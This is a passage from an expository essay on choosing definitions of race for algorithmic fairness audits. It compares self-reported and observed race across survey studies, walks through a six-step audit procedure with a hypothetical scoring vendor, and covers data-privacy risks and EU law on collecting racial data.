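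Another result fits this explanation. The predicted unemployment rate for Black men was 6.53% using the 2002 answers, but 4.84% using the default and 4.86% using the 1979 answers. If 26% of Black men had no data and were counted as zero, an average of 6.53% among the rest would become 4.83% overall. This doesn't prove that the error occurred, but Williams-Baron and Saperstein published their code, so other researchers can check.

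If the unemployment result is an artefact, the contrast within the labour market disappears. The similarity between wages and school discipline would remain, and it does not support using a separate measure for each domain. For depression, the detailed 1979 origins fitted best by AIC for women and the 2002 census categories for men, so the best-fitting measure depended on sex as well as outcome.

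The analysis also has no criminal justice outcome, so it provides no direct evidence about the domain where the case for using observed race seems strongest. The people who judged race were survey interviewers, not the employers or teachers whose perceptions could have directly affected wages and suspensions.

### Why a good fit can mislead

A definition can predict an outcome well without being a good measure of race. The detailed 1979 origins are the best definition for wages and school discipline by AIC, but Williams-Baron and Saperstein note that they include too many "Native American" answers because some respondents thought the category meant anyone born in America. The category still helps to predict wages, even though it mixes American Indians with people who misread the question.

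The problem is more serious if the outcome affects the label. Suppose 100 people of colour earn an average of $30,000 and 100 White people earn an average of $40,000. Interviewers see ten of the people of colour, who earn an average of $60,000, as White because they are well off. The average income of people seen as White rises to about $41,800, and the average for everyone else falls to about $26,700. The gap grows from $10,000 to about $15,100, and observed race now predicts income better than self-identified race, although nobody's income has changed.

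*How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality* (Rademakers and van Hoorn, 2024) found signs of this in the same youth survey. It compared four measures for 6,670 people: self-identified race and interviewer-assigned race, each recorded at an average age of about 18 and again in adulthood. The share of observations classified as people of colour ranged from 30.7%, using the race interviewers assigned in adulthood, to 38.4%, using early self-identification.

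The gaps between White people and people of colour in income, home ownership and employment were all largest when measured by race assigned in adulthood and smallest when measured by early self-identification. For home ownership, the largest gap was more than 40% larger than the smallest. Interviewers were more likely to start seeing a person of colour as White after that person's income rose. They were also more likely to switch from seeing someone as White to seeing them as non-White if that person lost their home.

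Most of the variation between the four measures came from who assigned race, not when. A person's adult income can't have influenced an interviewer's impression at 18, so this part of the difference is easier to explain by discrimination based on appearance. But interviewers could have reacted to the family's income at the time, which also affects later earnings.

Critics of Saperstein and Penner argue that the changes in assigned race could be recording errors. Rademakers and van Hoorn reply that random errors should also have produced changes in recorded gender, and they found none. This is weak support, because survey staff had corrected the recorded sex of at least 48 respondents after comparing it with other answers, according to Williams-Baron and Saperstein. Interviewers also usually find a person's sex easier to judge than their race.

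The order of the four measures may matter more to an auditor than which one fits best. The order was the same for all three outcomes, so an auditor who switched from self-identified race to race assigned in adulthood could expect to find a larger gap in each. But all three outcomes are economic, so they don't show whether the same would happen in courts or schools.

### Evidence for a single measure

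The main evidence against tailoring the definition comes from a 2017 study by the sociologists Junia Howell and Michael Emerson. They used a national survey, the Portraits of American Life Study, to compare five ways of classifying people on education, household income and self-rated health. One scheme used people's own answers to group them as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or American Indian. *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*, a summary in *Contexts* for general readers, reports that this scheme was the most useful overall and that interviewers' ratings of skin colour were the least.

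Williams-Baron and Saperstein cite the same study to support their finding that no single measure is always best. The results in Guluma and Saperstein's (2022) *Consistent Divisions or Methodological Decisions?* explain both readings. The five-group scheme did best overall, but a version with separate groups for Pacific Islanders and multiracial people did about as well, depending on the outcome. The two nearly tied schemes were based on similar answers, so they disagree much less than self-identified and observed race do.

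Howell and Emerson's results suggest that one measure of self-identified race can work reasonably well for education, income and health. But their five schemes did not include an interviewer's judgement of whether a person was Black or White, so the study could not show that self-identified race was better than observed race.

Contexts goes further and concludes from skin colour's poor result that these inequalities follow racial group membership, not appearance. But Howell and Emerson measured skin colour on a single scale from very light to very dark. That scale would fit the data badly if Asian Americans with medium skin earned more than White Americans with lighter skin, even if darker-skinned people earned less within every racial group. The Georgia sentencing study found this kind of within-group difference among Black men, and a comparison of whole schemes could easily miss it.

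Even with the same five groups, the ranking changed from one outcome to another. Asian respondents had the most education, followed by White respondents and then the other three groups. Asian and White respondents together ranked highest in household income. White respondents alone ranked highest in self-rated health, with Asian respondents among the four groups below them. One definition of race can therefore be used for several outcomes without implying that the same groups are worst off in each.

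### A survey that includes arrests

Guluma and Saperstein extended this work to a criminal justice outcome. They used a national survey that began with schoolchildren in 1994 and tested eight schemes on 10,169 people aged 24 to 32 in 2008. The outcomes were arrest, college completion, employment, home ownership, household income and health. Six of the eight schemes gave the best fit for at least one outcome by AIC or BIC.

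A scheme with separate Hispanic and multiracial groups had the best BIC for home ownership, college completion and household income, but only by three to five points each time. Skin colour was best for employment, although it had been the weakest measure overall in Howell and Emerson's study.

The arrest result challenges the idea that observed race suits criminal justice. The scheme that fitted arrest best by AIC used people's own answers from two survey rounds and accounted for changes between them. It also fitted best for household income and health. Across all six outcomes, schemes based on self-identification generally fitted better than those based on interviewers' classifications.

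This is not a fair test of how police see people, though, because the interviewers weren't police officers and their form had no Hispanic category. An officer who stopped Daniela might have seen her as Latina, but an interviewer with the same impression would have had to choose White, Black, Asian or American Indian. Some respondents may also have been arrested before they gave their second answer. If an arrest changes how people identify, as the research cited by Hanna and colleagues suggests, the scheme could fit well partly because it records a consequence of the arrest.

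*Mapping Multiplicity and Inconsistency in Racial/Ethnic Identification in Add Health* (Shiao, 2019) used the same survey to compare five ways of classifying people who reported several races, changed their answers or chose "other". The best method depended on whether the outcome was education, health or having been in an interracial relationship. Shiao saw signs that race has a different meaning for social contact than for inequality in education and health. This gives some support to choosing a measure to fit the setting, but the possible difference is not between institutions such as schools and workplaces.

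### Comparisons from Latin America

American surveys might exaggerate how stable racial categories are, since racial groups are less sharply separated in many Latin American countries. Bailey, Loveman and Muniz (2012), in *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil*, used a national survey that recorded each person's race in six formats. They showed that Brazil's racial composition changed with the format and recommended comparing estimates of inequality across several measures.

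The relationship between these measures can also change over time. *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* reports that light-skinned Brazilians became more likely to identify as Brown. But interviewers also started rating more people as light-skinned, which seems to account for some of the change. After the researchers held the distribution of skin colour constant, the predicted share of light-skinned people who identified as Brown rose only from 30% to 35%. An auditor who compared light-skinned Brazilians in different years could therefore mistake a change in the interviewers' ratings for a change in how people identify or are treated.

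Interviewers in different countries can also use the same colour chart differently. *Beyond pigmentocracy*, a 2026 study of skin colour and schooling in Latin America, warns that this can distort comparisons between countries and make the effect of skin colour look too small. Suppose darker-skinned people are equally disadvantaged in two countries, but interviewers in one rate skin colour less consistently. They will assign more people the wrong shade, which mixes people with more and less schooling within each shade and makes that country look more equal. The interviewers in this research also chose a shade only after the interview, when they had heard the person speak and might have learned about their education, so even a measure of skin colour may partly reflect social class.

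## How to choose a definition for a given audit

Most researchers who test algorithms for racial fairness don't explain how they define race. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 full-length papers that dealt with bias or unfairness and mentioned race. The papers came from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness.

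In 24 of these papers, race was only an example or a topic of general discussion. Another 12 left the groups abstract, so "group A" could stand for a race, a gender or anything else. The remaining 24 named specific groups, using 14 different sets of categories in total.

| Categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and White | 11 |
| More than two racial groups | 8 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
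| Skin tone | 2 |

Some papers used more than one set of racial categories, usually without explaining why. None used the exact census categories. Only three explained how they had classified multiracial people. One grouped them as "mixed", one grouped them as "other", and one left them out.

Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice, including nine of the 24 with specific categories. Some of the reasons had little to do with race. Some researchers merged everyone who was not White into one group because their algorithms could handle only two groups. One team had no data on race or any other sensitive attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no column in its dataset instead.

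Abdu read and coded the papers alone, and some authors may have explained their choices in supplements. Newer surveys cover different questions. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) found that 57 of 189 papers on AI bias dealt with race or ethnicity, while 151 dealt with gender. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted at least 77 papers that name Black communities across ten publication venues, but it used only titles and abstracts, which rarely explain how researchers defined race.

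Two papers from 2026 suggest that the choice still varies. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* divides the COMPAS defendants into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* uses the same data but keeps only the two largest groups, Black and White. The first paper therefore groups Hispanic defendants with Black defendants, while the second excludes them.

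The effect of this choice can be estimated from Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, who trained simple models on the COMPAS data and published error rates for each group. Working back from those percentages to numbers of people gives three different gaps for the same model:

| Groups compared | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 39.7% and 15.2% | 24 points |
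| Black and non-Black | 39.7% and 17.3% | 22 points |
| Non-White and White | 35.2% and 15.2% | 20 points |

Mickel's main concern was the choice of groups used to train a model. A model trained on White and Hispanic defendants wrongly flagged 34.8% of Black defendants, and one trained on Black and Hispanic defendants wrongly flagged 41.6%, although the two models had almost the same overall accuracy. Some of the other differences may be due to chance. For example, the false positive rate for Hispanic defendants fell from 22.8% to 15.8% between two models, a difference of four people out of 57.

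### Six steps

No standard procedure exists for choosing a definition. In health care, Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, write that people who build and use such models still lack a robust framework for decisions about race. But the published guidance agrees on enough for an auditor to work through six steps:

1. Name the harm.
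2. Find the step at which race affects the outcome.
3. Identify who perceives or records race at that step.
4. Choose the measure of race, the categories and the comparison group.
5. Record where each racial label came from.
6. Repeat the audit under another definition.

The figure to calculate depends on the harm an error would cause. The auditor needs to know whom the tool wrongly flagged if a high score leads to jail, but if it leads to tutoring, it is more important to know whom the tool missed.

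A measure that works for one harm may make no sense for another. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, describes a benchmark for stereotypes in language models whose developers took sentences such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and swapped in other groups. The result, "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", is not a common stereotype and may even be the reverse of one. Some measures, such as wage gaps, work well for many groups, but Wang asks researchers to justify every such transfer. Wang writes about transferring methods between race, gender and disability, but the same check is useful when a company takes a test designed for courts and uses it in a college.

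The next two steps determine whose view of race matters. Williams-Baron and Saperstein suggest starting with observed race if other people's perceptions affect the outcome, and with ancestry if inherited advantage or disadvantage does. Current racial identity is the better choice if people's understanding of themselves matters. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) likewise advises auditors to work out how unequal treatment is likely to happen before they collect any data. If the right measure doesn't exist, the auditor should say so and draw a narrower conclusion.

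A health technology company's test of its own software shows why the source of a race label matters. The software helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment in advance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports the test, which took patients' race only from clinical notes that stated it because the software had no other record of race. This is a sensible way to test how the software responds to a stated race, but a poor way to find out whether Black patients get fewer approvals, because it omits patients whose notes don't mention race and combines all the remaining non-White patients into one group.

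The categories should also be of the same kind. *From Minds to Models* (2026), a study of how language models describe racial groups, acknowledges that it mixed American census groups such as African American, broad regional groups such as Asian, and Indigenous Australian. If a model described Indigenous Australians differently from Asians, the reason might be that one label is much more specific than the other.

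An auditor must also decide how to code Hispanic and multiracial answers and which small groups to merge. The National Academies advise researchers to justify every merger. When there is no theoretical basis for the choice, Williams-Baron and Saperstein recommend testing the alternatives or keeping the more detailed categories.

Wang points out that the purpose of an audit limits how many groups it needs to cover. One well-chosen comparison may be enough to show that a supposedly fair model discriminates, while a legal audit has to cover the groups that the law protects.

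For the fifth step, Mickel designed a questionnaire called CIRCSheets. It covers who determined a person's race, whether people could choose more than one category, which groups the categories obscure, and whom the developers consulted. When Mickel filled it in for the COMPAS data, many of the answers were "unclear", which was useful because it showed what an auditor would need to ask the sheriff's office. A good entry might read: "Arresting officer's impression at booking; one category allowed; Hispanic treated as a race; never checked with the defendant."

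Mickel discussed the questionnaire with scholars of race but did not test whether it improves audits. It may not, since Williams-Baron and Saperstein report that similar guidelines at biomedical journals have not consistently improved published papers. The National Academies therefore want journals and funders to hold researchers to the rules. A court or college could similarly refuse to buy a tool whose audit doesn't explain its racial labels.

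### One tool, three customers

Suppose a company called Marlow sells a tool that uses a person's records and written answers to score how reliable they are likely to be. A court uses it to decide whom to release before trial, a college to decide which students to offer tutoring, and an employer to decide which applicants to interview. The six steps lead to a different audit for each use, rather than the single comparison of White and non-White people that Marlow would like to publish.

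| Customer | Harm | Where race has its effect | Main definition | What to compare | Other definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Jailing people who would have returned for trial | Police decisions about whom to arrest | Race recorded by the arresting officer | Share of people wrongly flagged | Self-reported race from an interview |
| College | Overlooking students who need help | Unequal schooling before college | Self-reported race, with students counted in every group they choose | Share of dropouts the tool failed to flag | Race as perceived by advisers |
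| Employer | Rejecting good applicants | The tool's response to how applicants write | Dialect in matched written answers | Scores for the same content | Self-reported race of real applicants |

The court's score depends heavily on past arrests, so officers' perceptions of race are the natural place to start. The auditor can calculate the false positive rate only for people the court released, because nobody knows whether those kept in jail would have returned for trial. If judges release hardly anyone with a high score, too few flagged people will be left to study.

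At the college, race can affect a student's score even if no one sees the student, because unequal schools may already have affected the student's grades. Self-reported race is therefore a better starting point. But if advisers have places for only half the flagged students, their choices could add another disparity. To test for that, the auditor would need to know how the advisers perceived each student's race.

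The employer's audit begins with the tool because it scores written answers. The auditor can submit pairs of answers with the same content, one in African American English and one in standard English. As a control, other pairs should compare standard English with a dialect that many White people speak. The auditor still needs real applicants' self-reported race to calculate the selection rates that American hiring law has traditionally used.

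Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident, could be counted as Black in the court's audit and as both Hispanic and "some other race" in the college's. The employer's main test would not include her, because it uses fictitious answers.

An auditor who repeats the audit under another definition learns the most by looking at the people whose labels differ between the two definitions. Suppose 1,000 released defendants came back for trial. Officers had recorded 400 of them as Black, and the tool had flagged 120 of these (30%). Officers had recorded the other 600 as White, and the tool had flagged 90 of these (15%). In interviews, 50 of the people recorded as White call themselves Black. The flag rates by self-reported race depend on how many of those 50 the tool had flagged.

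| Flagged among the 50 | Black false positive rate | White false positive rate | Gap by self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (16%) | 28.4% | 14.9% | 13.5 points |
| 15 (30%) | 30.0% | 13.6% | 16.4 points |

The gap is 15 points in both cases when measured by the officers' labels. In the first row, the tool flags these 50 people about as often as others whom officers see as White, which suggests that police perceptions matter. In the second row, it flags them as often as people whom officers see as Black, so the cause may be something that affects people however officers see them, such as poverty or poor schools.

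This is only a clue, because the 50 people may differ from other Black defendants in other ways, such as income. The margin of error for such a small group is also at least ten percentage points.

### Can anyone compare the results?

A drawback of tailoring the definition to each audit is that the results of the three audits can't be compared. A state government might want to know whether Black residents do worse in its courts than in its colleges, or whether outcomes in either have improved since last year.

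Using one definition of race everywhere would only partly solve this problem. Even if the court and the college both used self-reported race, a false positive rate for jail and a share of overlooked dropouts would not be directly comparable.

A better answer is to collect one common measure alongside the tailored one. Self-reported race is the obvious candidate because it matches the census and works reasonably well for several social outcomes. Marlow's customers could all report results by self-reported race for comparison and use their own main definition to investigate causes. This costs more, and the court may have to start asking defendants to report their race.

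To compare results over time, an auditor should keep people's original answers as well as the final categories. A college that adopts the 2024 federal categories could ask a sample of students both the old and new questions for a year. If 3% of the students who tick "White" on the old form tick only "Middle Eastern or North African" on the new one, the college can use that figure to estimate how much of any later change comes from the form.

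### Choosing a definition to get a result

Abdu and colleagues warn that someone could hide discrimination in an audit by picking categories that show equal results. Marlow's plan to compare White and non-White people could have this effect at the employer if high selection rates for Asian applicants offset low rates for Black applicants.

In a summary of the study for general readers, Abdu (2023) describes Louisiana's effort to weaken Black voters' power with the same tactic, by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

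Conversely, a critic of the tool could misuse the choice of definition by trying definitions until one shows a gap. If a tool treats everyone equally, each test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Definitions of race overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The usual remedy is to fix the main definition, the alternative and the comparison group in writing before anyone sees the results, then publish all of them. Williams-Baron and Saperstein add that researchers should share their code and never choose a definition by counting how many statistically significant results it produces. A more thorough option is *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and show the whole range of results, so readers can see whether a gap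 appears under most definitions or only one.

These rules don't prevent a slanted choice, since Marlow could register the White and non-White comparison in advance and publish it honestly. The audit also needs a stated reason for each choice and someone other than the vendor to judge it. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to consider the perspectives of the people a system affects most. At the court, these people would include defendants and their lawyers, who may know where race affects a case.

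A compulsory standard definition would stop auditors from picking whichever definition gives the result they want, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The youth survey's default variable was standard for decades, yet it was not the best fit for any of the outcomes tested.

### The risks of collecting racial data

Every definition except the dialect test requires data about real people, and Andrus and Villeneuve describe several ways such data can hurt them. Someone who obtains the data can use it to discriminate. Government agencies also increasingly request data from companies, and officials could guess a person's immigration status from their country of birth and language, which a file may contain even if it omits the status itself.

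Organisations also reuse data for purposes that people never agreed to. In 2019 the US government developed the PATTERN tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons began using it to help decide whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic, though its developers had not built it for that. Organisations could reuse racial labels collected for an audit in the same way.

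People have the most control over self-reported race because they know they are being asked and can refuse to answer, though refusals leave gaps in the data. Observed race is often the best measure for studying discrimination, and the data can be nearly complete. But people have the least say over it, because an officer or adviser can record it without their knowledge.

Auditors can reduce this problem by collecting less data. Andrus and Villeneuve note that paying people to label everyone in a large dataset costs too much, but that a small, high-quality set can work well when discrimination is likely to depend on perceived race. The college might ask advisers to record their impressions of 500 students, tell the students about it, give the labels only to an outside auditor and delete them after the audit. Interviews with students could reveal problems that data on race would not show, though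 they can't establish how common those problems are.

Refusing to collect data can also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and cities did not record patients' race, which hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. Organisations may also have selfish reasons to cite privacy. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may face legal liability, so its lawyers may prefer not to look for it.

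Andrus and Villeneuve also worry that whoever holds the data gets to decide what counts as unfair. If Marlow runs the court audit, it could define fairness as equal accuracy, when defendants care more about who goes to jail by mistake. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest starting from what the affected communities want to know. Here, that would mean consulting those communities at the first step, when the auditor names the harm.

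### Should auditors drop racial categories?

Doh and colleagues recommend dropping categorical race variables from machine learning and instead measuring the traits that lead to discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language and nationality. Affected communities and experts on the setting would help choose the traits.

This approach fits some audits very well. Marlow's tool receives only text from the employer's applicants, so dialect describes its input better than "Black" does. The approach also avoids treating racial categories as biological.

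Comparing people by dialect works less well when the decision-maker sorts people into racial categories. Suppose a hiring manager interviews 100 applicants she sees as Black and 100 she sees as White, and hires 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.40. Of the applicants she sees as Black, 40 speak African American English, and nobody else does. An auditor who compares people by dialect finds a hiring rate of 20% for those 40 and 39% for the other 160, a ratio of 0.52. The gap looks smaller because the 160 include 60 people whom the manager also rejected more often for being Black.

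Doh and colleagues could reply that the auditor should have measured several traits. But three traits with three levels each make 27 combinations, so 200 applicants would leave about seven people in each. A statistical model could estimate the effect of each trait without splitting applicants into groups, but it would still miss much of the discrimination if the manager reacts to the overall impression that someone is Black.

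Hanna and colleagues' objection to race-like categories, that people still sort each other by race, also applies here. An auditor can accept this and still use traits as the main measure whenever a machine or a person responds to them directly. At the employer, that would mean using dialect to test Marlow's tool and perceived race to test the manager.

### Where the law restricts racial data

Some auditors have little choice, because the law limits what they may collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data on racial or ethnic origin as sensitive. Andrus and Villeneuve wrote in 2022 that the regulation effectively allowed organisations to collect such data only under strict conditions of meaningful consent.

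Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets companies developing high-risk systems process racial data to find and correct bias. These systems include many tools for hiring, education and the courts. Companies may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access and re-use, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI, so auditors need to check the wording now in force.

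Under the text adopted in 2024, Marlow could audit its own tool in Europe, but the college that uses it could not rely on the same exception. The ban on sharing would make it hard for an outside auditor to check Marlow's work. Marlow would also have to delete the data, so it should run the audit under both definitions while it still has the labels.

Inferring race from names may not avoid these limits. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can also count as sensitive.

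Tests with fictitious people are easier to run because they need no real person's racial data. Marlow could send its tool matched applications that differ only in name or dialect. The cues would have to suit the country. In France, an auditor might compare traditional French names with names common among families from North Africa. Such a test can show how the tool responds to a name, but not whether unequal schooling gives real applicants lower scores.

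American law can restrict what an institution does after it finds a gap. Wang notes that courts apply a stricter test to an algorithm's use of race than to its use of gender. A public college might therefore be allowed to adjust Marlow's scores for gender but not for race. The college could still look for the step that causes the racial gap and change that step for everyone, for example by removing past school suspensions from the score.
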